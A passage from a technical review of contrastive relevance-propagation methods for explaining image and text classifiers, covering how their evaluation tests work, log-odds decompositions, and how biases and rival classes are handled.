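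It also claims that every conserving layer with $S$ lower neurons has a singular value of exactly $\sqrt{R/S}$, but the proof shows only that the largest singular value is at least this big. For the mixing layer in the three-class example, $R = S = 3$, so the claimed value is 1, but the singular values are about 1.010, 0.200 and 0.198.

The collapse depends on how much larger the first singular value is than the rest. In the mixing layer, the first is about five times the second, which is consistent with each layer shrinking the difference between classes by a factor of five. An upper limit on the largest singular value does not determine this ratio, so the analysis neither supports nor contradicts rank collapse.

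The paper's experiments are similarly ambiguous. They averaged maps over 25 to 100 altered copies of an image and compared two such averages. Once scaled to the same length, the two averages differed two to five times as much for the gradient as for z-plus. The stability of z-plus is useful in practice, but a map that depends little on the upper layers would also be stable.

The paper's limits on pixel values also don't carry over directly to subtracted maps, because they assume non-negative starting weights that sum to 1. Under that assumption, each z-plus pixel lies between 0 and 1. If the starting weights instead sum to zero, with one unit of positive relevance and one of negative, linearity gives a range from −1 to 1. This guaranteed range is twice as wide, but the difference between two classes may be a tiny fraction of it, so averages that settle quickly for plain z-plus could still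 be too noisy to show that difference.

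## Do the published tests measure class discrimination?

A test can detect class discrimination only if it compares maps for at least two classes in the same image or explains a class that doesn't dominate the image. Many of the published scores for relevance propagation come from tests that do neither. A program that always returned the contrastive LRP (CLRP) map for the predicted class, whichever class the user requested, would have no class discrimination, but it would score exactly as well as CLRP in any test that uses only the predicted class. Using the labelled class instead changes little, because VGG-16 predicts the labelled class for about 70 per cent of ImageNet images.

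### Tests with one class per image

Pointing and segmentation scores on single-object images measure how well a map separates the object from its background. Gu and colleagues took CLRP's higher pointing accuracy on ImageNet as a sign that subtraction removes relevance from "the cluttered background or non-target objects". Most of these images have only one prominent object, so removing relevance from the background alone would raise the score.

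Segmentation tests can rank a method that does not separate classes above one that does. On the ImageNet segmentation benchmark, Nam and colleagues report 60.81 for relative sectional propagation (RSP), which separates classes, and 59.46 for relative attributing propagation (RAP), which they say does not. Grad-CAM also separates classes but scored 52.14, probably because its maps are too coarse to follow an object's outline.

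Masking tests have the same problem. Guided backpropagation scored higher than CLRP in Gu and colleagues' ablation test on VGG-16, although it barely responds to the class. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025) cites an experiment in which an adversarial attack changed a network's label but not the guided backpropagation map. A high score in the ablation test is therefore no evidence of class discrimination.

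The three-class example suggests a reason for the result. Erasing one unit at a time has the following effect on the zebra class.

| Unit erased | Zebra logit | Zebra probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 49.5% |
| Stripes | 2 | 0.2% |
| Grass | 2 | 46.8% |
| Trunk | 8 | 99.5% |

Gu and colleagues measured the activation of the class neuron. By that measure, stripes and grass are equally important, because erasing either lowers the zebra's logit by 4. CLRP1, the version of CLRP that subtracts the rival classes, ranks stripes above grass because grass also supports the elephant, but this doesn't improve its score on the test. It would improve its score on a test based on probability, because erasing the grass hardly changes the zebra's probability relative to the elephant's.

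Masking also has more general weaknesses. Mumuni and Mumuni report that the ranking of methods can depend on whether the experimenter removes the most or least relevant pixels first. The altered images also differ from the training images, so the network may be reacting to the patch itself. Mumuni and Mumuni describe Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong attribution that outscored leading methods on existing metrics.

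### Masking for the second most probable class

Iwana and colleagues avoided much of this problem by repeating the masking test for the second most probable class. A program that always returns the map of the predicted class would do badly on this test, as plain LRP did. Softmax-gradient LRP (SGLRP) did best.

Measuring probability somewhat favours SGLRP, because the method itself uses probability. But CLRP, which starts from a logit, also beat guided Grad-CAM at every patch size, so the advantage of subtraction doesn't come only from this overlap between method and score.

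It is less clear what the methods are distinguishing, because the test mixes finding a different object with finding the features that separate two classes on the same object. Iwana and colleagues chose the second most probable class to bring in objects other than the labelled one, such as the spider on a web. But ImageNet has many closely related classes, and the second most probable class is often another name for the same animal. Masking a feature that favours one bird species would make a similar species more probable, even with only one bird in the picture. Iwana and colleagues don't report separate results for the two cases.

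### The saliency bias hypothesis

Gur, Ali and Wolf (2021), in *Visualization of Supervised and Self-Supervised Neural Networks via Attribution Guided Factorization*, propose that conspicuous, strongly active features dominate a heatmap whichever class it explains. They call this saliency bias. In their view, existing methods find the regions that matter most to the top prediction but miss the regions that support other classes. Gur and Wolf had helped to develop RAP, but the paper describes it as class-agnostic.

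Gur and colleagues compared the methods on VGG-19, using images with two clearly visible objects and making one map for each object. RAP and LRP with the z-plus rule each gave similar maps for the two objects. CLRP and SGLRP separated the objects but concentrated on edges and left the boundary between object and background unclear. This is the right kind of comparison for testing class discrimination, but they judged the maps by eye on sample images.

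Their main numerical test masks a growing part of each image, beginning with the least relevant pixels, and records the network's accuracy on the ImageNet validation set. A large area under the accuracy curve means the network still recognises images when only the highest-ranked pixels remain. They ran the test with maps for the predicted class and again with maps for the labelled class. They also measured segmentation on ImageNet and on Pascal VOC 2012, where they trained a multi-label classifier and explained every class with a probability above 0.5. All figures below are on a scale of 0 to 100, and higher is better.

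| Method | Masking: predicted class | Masking: labelled class | ImageNet pixel accuracy | VOC pixel accuracy | VOC mean average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, z-plus | 26.8 | 26.8 | 74.9 | 66.6 | 40.8 |
| RAP | 38.7 | 38.7 | 78.8 | 72.8 | 39.6 |
| CLRP | 29.8 | 31.6 | 53.3 | 72.8 | 37.9 |
| SGLRP | 29.9 | 32.4 | 54.5 | 73.1 | 32.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 37.8 | 39.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 41.7 |
| Gur and colleagues' method | 38.9 | 40.0 | 79.9 | 77.5 | 45.9 |

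The difference between the two masking columns is better evidence of class discrimination than the scores themselves. When the network classifies an image correctly, the predicted and labelled classes are the same and so are the maps, so the whole difference comes from misclassified images. It is zero for z-plus and RAP, 1.8 points for CLRP and 2.5 for SGLRP. If VGG-19 misclassifies about 30 per cent of the images, as VGG-16 does, these gains amount to roughly 6 and 8 points on the misclassified images.

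A map scores well on these tests mostly by covering the object. RAP scores more than 6 points higher than SGLRP even for the labelled class, although RAP's score is the same for either class. Contrastive maps give low or negative values to parts of the object that also support rival classes. A test that removes the lowest-valued pixels first deletes those parts early, even though the network may need them to recognise the object.

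The segmentation results are harder to interpret. CLRP and SGLRP score about 20 points below z-plus in pixel accuracy on ImageNet but 6 points above it on VOC, where images can contain several classes. The gain on VOC may not come from class discrimination, because RAP gains just as much there without separating classes. Z-plus also has a higher mean average precision than both contrastive methods. Pixel accuracy counts correctly labelled background, so a map that marks very little can score well if the objects are small.

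Gur and colleagues use the same version of CLRP as Sixt and colleagues, in which the rival classes keep their own logits and can get very large weights. This might explain some of what Gur and colleagues call the "volatile outputs" of CLRP, so their scores may understate how well CLRP performs when the rival classes share the weight evenly.

### Images with several labelled objects

The RSP paper has the largest numerical comparison on images with several objects. Nam and colleagues played the pointing game on VOC 2007 and COCO 2014 with VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They carried every map except Grad-CAM's down to the first convolution, whereas Zhang and colleagues had stopped at an intermediate layer. They scored maps for every labelled class in an image, then only for the labelled classes the network had predicted. The results for VGG-16 on VOC 2007 are accuracies in per cent. Difficult images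 contain a small target and at least one other category.

| Method | All images, every label | Difficult images, every label | All images, predicted labels | Difficult images, predicted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 75.8 | 53.0 | 88.0 | 78.4 |
| Excitation backpropagation | 73.5 | 52.0 | 85.6 | 74.2 |
| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | 76.6 | 63.4 | 85.6 | 78.4 |
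| RSP, predicted classes as rivals | 84.9 | 71.2 | 94.6 | 90.3 |
| RSP, all other classes as rivals | 78.5 | 62.7 | 88.1 | 79.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 86.6 | 74.0 | 94.5 | 92.4 |

With every label included, guided backpropagation comes within 1 point of contrastive excitation backpropagation on the full set but falls more than 10 points behind on the difficult images, so averaging over all images hides most of the difference. The contrast adds 11.4 points to excitation backpropagation on the difficult images, close to the 11.7 points Zhang and colleagues had found with this network and dataset. On the difficult COCO images, it adds 11.3 points.

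Restricting the test to predicted labels removes contrastive excitation backpropagation's advantage over guided backpropagation on VGG-16, where both score 78.4 per cent on the difficult images. On ResNet-50, the contrastive method keeps a clear lead under the same restriction, with 88.7 per cent compared with 75.6. Nam and colleagues argue for the restriction because an explanation of a class the network hasn't recognised is likely to mislead. This is reasonable, but the objects a network misses are probably the less conspicuous ones, and leaving them out makes the test easier for a method that just finds whatever stands out. Future tests should report results with and without the restriction.

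Nam and colleagues didn't include CLRP, SGLRP or RAP in this comparison. The figures still support CLRP indirectly, because CLRP2, the version that reverses the target's weights, is nearly the same as contrastive excitation backpropagation.

Even the difficult images don't rule out a lucky hit by a map that never changes. A grid test does so by construction. The experimenter joins several images of different classes into one picture, makes a map for each class, and measures the share of relevance that falls in the correct cell. Suppose a method produces the same map for all $n$ classes and puts a fraction $f_k$ of its positive relevance in cell $k$. Its average score is then

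$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} f_k = \frac{1}{n},$$

because the fractions add up to 1. With four cells this is 25 per cent, however well the map outlines any of the objects.

Grid tests also score useful background more fairly than box tests do. Vukadin and colleagues point out that a segmentation of the object can leave out evidence the model relied on. A box test counts relevance on the grass around a zebra as an error, but a grid test counts it as correct because the grass is in the zebra's cell.

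A network trained on single photographs may not recognise the classes in a mosaic, so the experimenter has to check that each class still has a high score. A mosaic test also measures only coarse location, so a map can get a perfect score even if the lower layers always produce the same local detail and the class changes only how bright that detail is. Vukadin and colleagues' combined score includes a mosaic test, but it doesn't measure class discrimination alone.

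### Overlap between maps for different classes

A more direct approach is to compare the maps. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, make one map for the most probable class and another for the second most probable, then select the strongest 5 per cent of pixels in each. They measure overlap as the proportion of selected pixels that the two maps share. For each method and network, they use a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether the median overlap is below 50 per cent.

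The test covered five methods related to class activation mapping, which build a heatmap from weighted feature maps. For each dataset, it used a sample of 1,000 validation images, keeping only those that the network classified correctly. The p-values for ImageNet follow. A method passed if its p-value was below 0.05.

| Method | ConvNeXt-Large | DenseNet-201 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
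| Grad-CAM | 0.87 | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.018 | < 0.0001 | 1 | < 0.0001 |
| ScoreCAM | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 1 |
| AblationCAM | 1 | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| LayerCAM | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| CASE | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |

The five existing methods passed in 10 of 20 cases, and half of those passes came from DenseNet. When Williamson and colleagues took the DenseNet maps from the final normalisation layer instead of the last convolution, only ScoreCAM of the five still passed, so the result depends on the layer as well as the method. Grad-CAM failed in some cases even though other researchers treat it as class-specific. It may give different maps for a cat and a dog in different parts of an image but similar maps for two likely labels of the same object.

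CASE, the paper's own method, changes the gradient that Grad-CAM uses. It averages the gradients of the three classes that the network most often confuses with the target, then removes the part of the target's gradient that points in the direction of that average. The overlap hardly changed with one, five or ten rival classes instead of three.

Williamson and colleagues also masked the strongest 5 per cent of pixels and measured the fall in the predicted class's probability. On VGG-19, LayerCAM and ScoreCAM caused the largest falls, 0.154 and 0.147, although both had failed the overlap test. CASE caused a fall of 0.132, and Grad-CAM++, which had passed the overlap test, caused the smallest, 0.102. Gu and colleagues' ablation showed the same pattern, with guided backpropagation performing best. Williamson and colleagues suggest that masking strongly active regions shared by several classes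 can reduce confidence more than masking the features that distinguish one class.

Low overlap doesn't show that either map is right, because two random maps would share about 5 per cent of their selected pixels and easily pass the overlap test. Maps with a median overlap just under 50 per cent, nearly ten times the chance level, can also pass if the sample is large enough. When two labels describe the same object, some overlap may be correct, because the network may use the same feature for both.

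Williamson and colleagues did not run the test on any form of LRP. Plain z-plus maps should overlap almost completely on VGG-16, because they differ mainly in brightness and the test uses only the order of the pixels. But a tiny difference can change that order. In the three-class example with two mixing layers, the zebra map is 0.38, 0.36, 0.26 and the elephant map is 0.36, 0.38, 0.26. The maps are nearly identical, but their strongest pixels differ, so an overlap score based on one pixel would be zero. Reporting the similarity of the whole maps alongside the overlap would reveal such cases.

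SGLRP would often pass automatically. Let $M_1$ and $M_2$ be the z-plus maps for the two leading classes. If the remaining classes have little probability even compared with the second, the SGLRP maps before clipping are approximately

$$p_1p_2(M_1 - M_2) \quad \text{and} \quad p_1p_2(M_2 - M_1).$$

The two maps are negatives of each other, so no pixel can be positive in both. Their overlap would be zero even if $M_1 - M_2$ contained only rounding errors. For SGLRP, the test must therefore also check that the selected pixels matter to the right class.

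The test would be more informative for CLRP1. With 1,000 classes, CLRP1 subtracts almost the same average map from both $M_1$ and $M_2$, so the subtraction doesn't prevent the two results from overlapping. The maps for two similar birds could keep many of the same pixels, and the overlap would then measure the weakness with similar classes that Gu and colleagues acknowledged.

### The missing comparison with composite rules

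None of these studies compares CLRP or SGLRP with a composite rule on the same images. Gu and colleagues and Iwana and colleagues used z-plus as their LRP baseline, and Gur and colleagues added only a uniform alpha-beta rule. Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested composites but didn't include a contrastive method. Williamson and colleagues discuss contrastive LRP but left it out of their experiments. They explain that it belongs to a different family of methods, and they list the omission as a limitation.

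Composite and contrastive scores can't be compared across separate papers. Kohlbrenner and colleagues and Nam and colleagues both used VOC 2007, but the former tested composites on CaffeNet and measured the share of relevance inside a box, while the latter reported contrastive results for VGG-16 and ResNet-50 using only the highest point. Gu writes in his dissertation that the evaluations show CLRP "generates better explanations than the LRP". This is true on most of the published measures when LRP uses z-plus throughout, but it isn't evidence that CLRP beats the composites that LRP's developers recommend.

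A direct experiment would keep the network and its convolutional-layer rules fixed and vary two things independently: whether propagation starts from a single logit or from a contrast between classes, and whether the dense layers use z-plus or the signed epsilon rule. With the signed rule, CLRP2 can't supply the contrast, because reversing all the class neuron's weights leaves its signed shares unchanged, and the two maps cancel completely. Propagating the difference between two logits would work. For the zebra minus the elephant in the three-class example, this gives 6 for stripes, −6 for the trunk and 0 for grass.

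The images should contain two objects that the network recognises, in boxes that don't overlap. Each method would produce a map for each class, and the pair would count as a success only if each map's highest point lay on the correct object. Any method that returns the same map for both classes would score zero, including the program that always explains the predicted class. Random maps would show how often a pair succeeds by chance. To check that the network relied on the objects and not on their surroundings, the test would cover each object in turn and measure the change in the difference between the two logits.

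Similar classes need a separate test when they apply to the same object, because location can't distinguish them. Wang and Wang's experiment, which blurred everything except the pixels marked as positive for one bird species, is a good template. If composites matched the contrastive methods on pairs of objects but did worse on pairs of species, the choice between them would depend on the question a user wants to answer. If combining the signed rule with a contrast did better than either alone on both tests, there would be little reason to use just one.

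## What a subtracted map means and what it leaves out

Plain and subtracted relevance maps can highlight different pixels for the same prediction without either being wrong, because they measure different things. Plain LRP shows what supports one class's score. *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (2016), which applies LRP to text classifiers, describes this as explaining a class "in isolation from other classes". Softmax-gradient LRP (SGLRP) and CLRP1, the version of contrastive LRP that subtracts the rival classes, show what supports the class more than it supports its rivals. CLRP2, which reverses the target's own weights, compares the evidence for a class with the evidence against it, without using the rival classes.

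In the three-class example, the epsilon rule gives grass 4 of the zebra's 6 points. This is correct, because the zebra's logit would fall to 2 without the grass. CLRP1 and SGLRP give grass slightly negative values, so it drops out of the zebra's explanation. That is also reasonable, because grass adds the same 4 points to the elephant and so doesn't affect which of the two animals scores higher.

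### When to use each kind of map

An unsubtracted map, with a signed rule in the upper layers, is better for finding everything that raises a score. Suppose a developer suspects that an animal classifier relies on the background. Zebras and elephants both tend to stand on grass, so grass may raise both scores equally, and subtraction would then hide it. Samek and colleagues similarly warn that a medical model may rely on artefacts in tissue images that are unrelated to the disease. An artefact that counts equally towards several diagnoses would disappear from a subtracted map.

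Subtraction is more useful for explaining why the network preferred one class to a similar one. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a spoonbill. An ordinary Grad-CAM map for "spoonbill" highlights the shape and colour of the body, while the paper's map for "spoonbill rather than flamingo" highlights the neck, because flamingos have a longer, S-shaped neck.

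Wang and Wang show that the ordinary map can mislead in such a case. Their classifier gave a photograph a probability of 0.731 for "northern fulmar" and 0.221 for "black-footed albatross". They blurred the pixels that the ordinary Grad-CAM map marked as negative for the albatross, which should have raised its probability, but the probability fell to 0.013. When they used the weighted contrast to choose the pixels instead, it rose to 0.835. They conclude that maps of the logit are better for locating objects and maps of the probability are better for contrasting the classes.

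A subtracted map can still show that a model relies on the background if the background favours one class. Eriksson and colleagues found such a case among their bird images, where the weighted contrast for the top class concentrated on a few spots outside the bird. They also note that a contrast can be useful when one class dominates, because that class may be wrong and a developer may want to compare it with the correct one.

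### Missing totals, clipping and scaling

A subtracted map lacks the total that makes plain relevance easy to interpret. When relevance is conserved, the pixels' relevance values add up to the logit, so if the logit is 6, one can say that a region contributed 4 of those 6 points. Samek and colleagues extend this to whole datasets by summing relevance over groups of features and inputs. For example, in a model that predicts the strength of concrete, they compare the total contributions of age and composition. The values in a CLRP1 or SGLRP map add up to zero before clipping, whatever the logit is, so a region's sum shows only whether it received more relevance for the target than for the rivals.

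The scale of the maps also differs between images. CLRP1 values are proportional to the target's logit, while SGLRP values are proportional to $p_t(1-p_t)$, where $p_t$ is the target's probability. This factor shrinks towards zero as a prediction becomes certain, so uncertain predictions would dominate an average of unscaled SGLRP maps over many images.

Clipping then removes every negative value, including the evidence for rival classes, so the values no longer sum to zero. Only the first pixel remains in the zebra's CLRP1 and SGLRP maps. The second pixel, which holds most of the evidence for the elephant, looks the same as irrelevant background.

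Display scaling usually follows, and it hides how large the difference was. One number printed beside the heatmap would restore this information. Let $M_t$ be the target's z-plus map and $\bar M$ the weighted average of the rivals' maps, each scaled to sum to 1. Neither has negative values, so the positive part of their difference sums to

$$\sum_i \max(0,\, M_{t,i} - \bar M_i) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \left| M_{t,i} - \bar M_i \right|.$$

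This is the fraction of the relevance that would have to move to turn one map into the other. For the zebra, it is 10 per cent with one mixing layer and about a millionth of a per cent with eleven.

Normalisation can even create a map's positive and negative colours. Eriksson and colleagues adapted FullGrad, a gradient method that also counts the influence of biases, by removing the step that takes absolute values. The resulting maps contained only negative values, but after normalisation they had positive and negative areas much like those of contrastive Grad-CAM. Red areas in such a map are only less negative than the rest, so a reader needs to know whether the zero point comes from the network or from the plotting.

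### The choice of rivals

A subtracted map also depends on which classes the network's output layer contains. Suppose a developer adds a second zebra class with the same weights as the first. SGLRP gives this copy about half of the rivals' total weight. The zebra's map keeps its pattern but shrinks to about half its strength, (0.050, −0.050, −0.001), because subtracting a copy of the target's map only weakens the result.

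Classes that are nearly identical do change the pattern. If they have a combined weight $w$ among the rivals, with an average map $M_b$, and the remaining rivals have an average map $M_r$, the subtracted map is

$$w\,(M_t - M_b) + (1-w)\,(M_t - M_r).$$

For example, suppose nine other zebra species each have the same probability as the elephant and all have the map (0.38, 0.30, 0.32), while the target's map is (0.40, 0.30, 0.30). With the sofa left out, $w$ is 0.9 and the result is (0.028, −0.010, −0.018). The third pixel was neutral when the elephant was the only rival, but it is now the most negative, even though the image and the target's own weights have not changed.

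The effect on CLRP1 depends on the number of similar classes, not on their probabilities. The water ouzel's CLRP1 map mostly shows what makes the animal a bird when the labels are ImageNet's, but the same photograph could produce a map of what distinguishes its species if all the labels were bird species.

Prabhushankar and colleagues calculated a separate contrast for each of the 999 rivals of "bull-mastiff" in an ImageNet photograph. Most of the maps were the same, highlighting the dog's face whether the rival was a golf ball or a minibus. The map for "boxer", a similar breed, instead highlighted a difference in the snout. An average over all rivals would mostly reproduce the common map and hide this more informative difference. For a question about two breeds, it is therefore better to contrast those two directly than to use every class in the label set.

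### Decomposing the log-odds

Naming a single rival also makes it possible to keep an exact total. The denominator of the softmax cancels in the ratio of two probabilities. For a target $t$ and a rival $r$,

$$\log\frac{p_t}{p_r} = \log\frac{e^{z_t}}{e^{z_r}} = z_t - z_r.$$

This quantity is the log-odds of the target against the rival. It is zero when the two classes are equally probable, and each increase of 1 multiplies the ratio of the target's probability to the rival's by about 2.7.

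To explain it, one places a starting relevance of $+z_t$ on the target and $-z_r$ on the rival, and uses the epsilon rule with a negligible epsilon in the last layer. With no biases, unit $i$ receives

$$R_i = \frac{a_i w_{it}}{z_t}\,z_t - \frac{a_i w_{ir}}{z_r}\,z_r = a_i\,(w_{it} - w_{ir}),$$

and these values sum to $z_t - z_r$. Any conserving rule in the layers below preserves the total.

Subtracting the elephant's contributions (−2, 4, 4) from the zebra's (4, −2, 4) leaves (6, −6, 0) on the units. One mixing layer turns this into pixel values of (1.2, −1.2, 0). These sum to 0, which is the true difference between the logits, since both are 6. Grass contributes zero because it adds the same amount to both logits.

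The sum is nonzero for some pairs. The zebra's logit exceeds the sofa's by 4, so the network assigns the zebra about 55 times the sofa's probability. The units receive (4, −2, 2) and the pixels receive (2.0, 0.8, 1.2), and both sets sum to 4.

CLRP rescales the rival class's starting relevance to match the target's, so it doesn't decompose the log-odds. Under the z-plus rule, it needs this rescaling to cancel the part of the map that all classes share. The following results for zebra against sofa show the effect of changing the starting values, the rule in the last layer, or both.

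| Start (zebra, sofa) | Rule in last layer | Stripes | Trunk | Grass | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, −2 | Epsilon | 4 | −2 | 2 | 4 |
| 6, −6 | Epsilon | 4 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| 6, −2 | Z-plus | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 6, −6 (as in CLRP) | Z-plus | 3 | 0 | −3 | 0 |

Grass adds 4 to the zebra logit and 2 to the sofa logit, so it favours the zebra by 2. Rescaling makes grass appear to favour the sofa. With the original logits, the z-plus rule gives the correct total but omits the trunk's evidence against the zebra. An exact explanation therefore needs both the original logits and the signed rule.

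The log-odds decomposition also passes Wang and Wang's test, which adds the same amount to a feature's weight for every class, because the addition cancels in $w_{it} - w_{ir}$. SGLRP with z-plus fails this test.

A map can have the exact total and still put relevance in the wrong place. If the z-plus layers below have collapsed, they spread the total in the same fixed pattern as before. With eleven mixing layers, the zebra-against-sofa map would be (1.5, 1.5, 1.0), which still sums to 4. But the first two pixels would be equal, even though stripes favour the zebra and the trunk counts against it. Only the choice of rules in the lower layers can prevent this.

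Merging the two classes into one output neuron with weights $w_{it} - w_{ir}$ and starting the propagation from its value can erase the map. For the zebra against the elephant, that value is 0, so the epsilon rule would return a blank map instead of (6, −6, 0). Calculating the products $a_i(w_{it} - w_{ir})$ directly avoids the division.

### Several rivals at once

Samek and colleagues describe a related method for all rivals together. They explain the log-odds of the target against everything else by adding two layers to the network. The lower layer calculates the difference between the target's logit and each rival's, and the upper layer takes a soft minimum of these differences:

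$$\log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = -\log\sum_{k \neq t} e^{-(z_t - z_k)}.$$

The smallest difference, which is the one for the strongest rival class, influences the result most. Samek and colleagues call this result the logit, in the statistical sense, but it is not the class score.

Samek and colleagues compare explanations of the class score and the log-odds for a photograph of a passenger car and a locomotive. Both vehicles contribute positively to the score for "passenger car", but the locomotive contributes negatively to the log-odds because it makes the competing class more probable. They take this as a reason to define precisely which quantity an explanation is about.

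With several rivals, a weighted average of the pairwise maps no longer sums exactly to the log-odds. If $\alpha_k$ is rival $k$'s share of the rivals' total probability, then

$$\log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \sum_{k \neq t}\alpha_k\,(z_t - z_k) + \sum_{k \neq t}\alpha_k \log \alpha_k.$$

The last term is zero for a single rival and becomes more negative as more rivals share the probability evenly. For the zebra, the average difference is 0.072 and the last term is −0.090, giving log-odds of −0.018. The last term depends on how the probability is divided among the rivals and can't be assigned to any particular unit, so only the comparison with a single rival can be fully divided into contributions from units.

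Prabhushankar and colleagues' contrast is close to a single-rival comparison when the network is confident. They backpropagate $-\log p_r$, the loss if the rival were the correct class. The derivative with respect to each logit is that class's probability, with 1 subtracted for the rival. If the target's probability is close to 1, the derivative is about +1 for the target, −1 for the rival and 0 for the rest, which matches the derivative of $z_t - z_r$. When the network is less certain, other classes also enter the comparison.

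### Biases

Part of the log-odds comes from biases and not from any pixel. Suppose the zebra neuron had a bias of 1, so that its logit was 7 and the log-odds of zebra against elephant were 1. The units would still receive (6, −6, 0), which sums to 0, so the full log-odds of 1 would come from the bias.

Many implementations ignore biases in the backward pass to conserve relevance. They would spread the zebra's 7 points over its three contributions, giving about (6.67, −6.33, 0.67). The sum would be correct, but grass would appear to be evidence for the zebra when it is evidence for neither animal. Leaving the bias out of the map and reporting its share separately is more accurate. Biases in lower layers need to be handled the same way.

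*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* suggests checking an implementation by setting all the model's biases to zero. The relevances should then add up to the model's output. If they don't, the implementation probably has an error or uses a rule that doesn't conserve relevance.

### Logit differences in language models

Language-model researchers already explain logit differences. *A Close Look* uses sentences in which the model must choose between the singular and plural form of a verb. It propagates the logit of the predicted form minus that of the other form, and checks whether the relevance falls on the verb's subject. It tests models from the BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3 families on about 29,000 sentences.

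On the smallest Llama model, one of the two highest-scoring tokens belonged to the subject in 69.0 per cent of cases for LRP and 88.4 per cent for AttnLRP, which also propagates relevance through the attention weights. Gradient times input reached 36.5 per cent and random scores 24.1 per cent. On the smaller GPT-2 model, LRP did slightly better than AttnLRP. Explaining logit differences can locate the relevant word well, but we can't tell whether the subtraction helped because the study includes no single-logit maps.

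The signs were less informative. The study also counted how often tokens in the subject had positive relevance and all other tokens had zero or negative relevance. LRP and AttnLRP both scored below chance on this measure for every model. The study concludes that one shouldn't expect the sign to change at the edge of the subject. A positive value in a log-odds map means the token pushed the model towards one verb form, and words outside the subject can do that too.

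*Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5 to classify texts, and compared plain LRP with LRP of a logit difference. For RoBERTa, the plain and contrastive relevances had a correlation above 0.99 on two datasets of positive and negative statements. Eberle and colleagues suggest that with only two classes, evidence for one is already evidence against the other. Training may explain this, because it changes the two classes' softmax weights by equal and opposite amounts. If both sets of weights start near zero, each logit ends up close to the negative of the other, so their difference is about twice the target's logit.

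They then used biographies of people in five medical professions. For each of 100 biographies, three crowdworkers marked the words that explained why the person was, for example, a surgeon (the plain question) or a surgeon rather than a physician (the contrastive question). They marked about four words on average for the contrastive question, compared with eight for the plain one. In one surgeon's biography, they marked "medical degree" only for the plain question. The phrase plays the same role as grass in the three-class example, since it supports both professions.

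The models' plain and contrastive explanations agreed with the human ones about equally well. Their agreement scores differed by at most 0.06, where 1 is perfect agreement. Eberle and colleagues conclude that people don't necessarily explain decisions contrastively. This weakens Wang and Wang's argument that people who ask for an explanation implicitly want a contrast.

However, the comparison probably understates the effect of subtraction. Eberle and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring words, as many as the annotators had marked, and discarded the scores themselves. So a contrast that turned a low-ranking word from positive to negative would not have changed the result.

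### Negative values in relative attributing propagation

Relative attributing propagation (RAP) has a different drawback. A negative value in its maps means that the pixel had little influence on the output, whereas in a log-odds map it means that the pixel counted towards the rival class.

The boundary between positive and negative is also relative, because the size of RAP's uniform shift depends on how many neurons are active. If the excess relevance in a layer is 2, a neuron that has received 0.3 ends up at −0.2 when four neurons are active and at 0.25 when forty are, even though its own contribution is the same in both cases.

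Subtracting one class's RAP map from another's doesn't recover the missing evidence against a class. Suppose the trunk's weight for the zebra were −3, so that stripes, trunk and grass contributed 4, −6 and 4. RAP would give the trunk 43 per cent of the zebra's relevance and 40 per cent of the elephant's. Subtracting the maps would make the trunk appear to favour the zebra slightly, although the trunk is the strongest evidence against the zebra.

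### Stating the explained quantity

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that an attribution has meaning only relative to the assumptions behind it, and proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting them. When two methods disagree, it recommends first confirming that both explain the same output at the same level of detail, then comparing their reference points and measuring their approximation errors. The methods really disagree only if all of these match. An epsilon map of the zebra's logit and an SGLRP map fail the first check, so their disagreement about grass doesn't show that either is wrong.

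The taxonomy makes a similar point about the reference input that some methods use as a baseline. The result necessarily depends on the baseline, and this is a fault only if the researcher doesn't state the baseline or claims that the result is the only correct one. The same applies to the choice of rivals. A useful caption for an LRP map would name the explained quantity, the rivals and their weights, the rule used in each layer, the treatment of biases, and any clipping or scaling. For the log-odds, it could also give the total and the biases' share, so that readers could check the sum.
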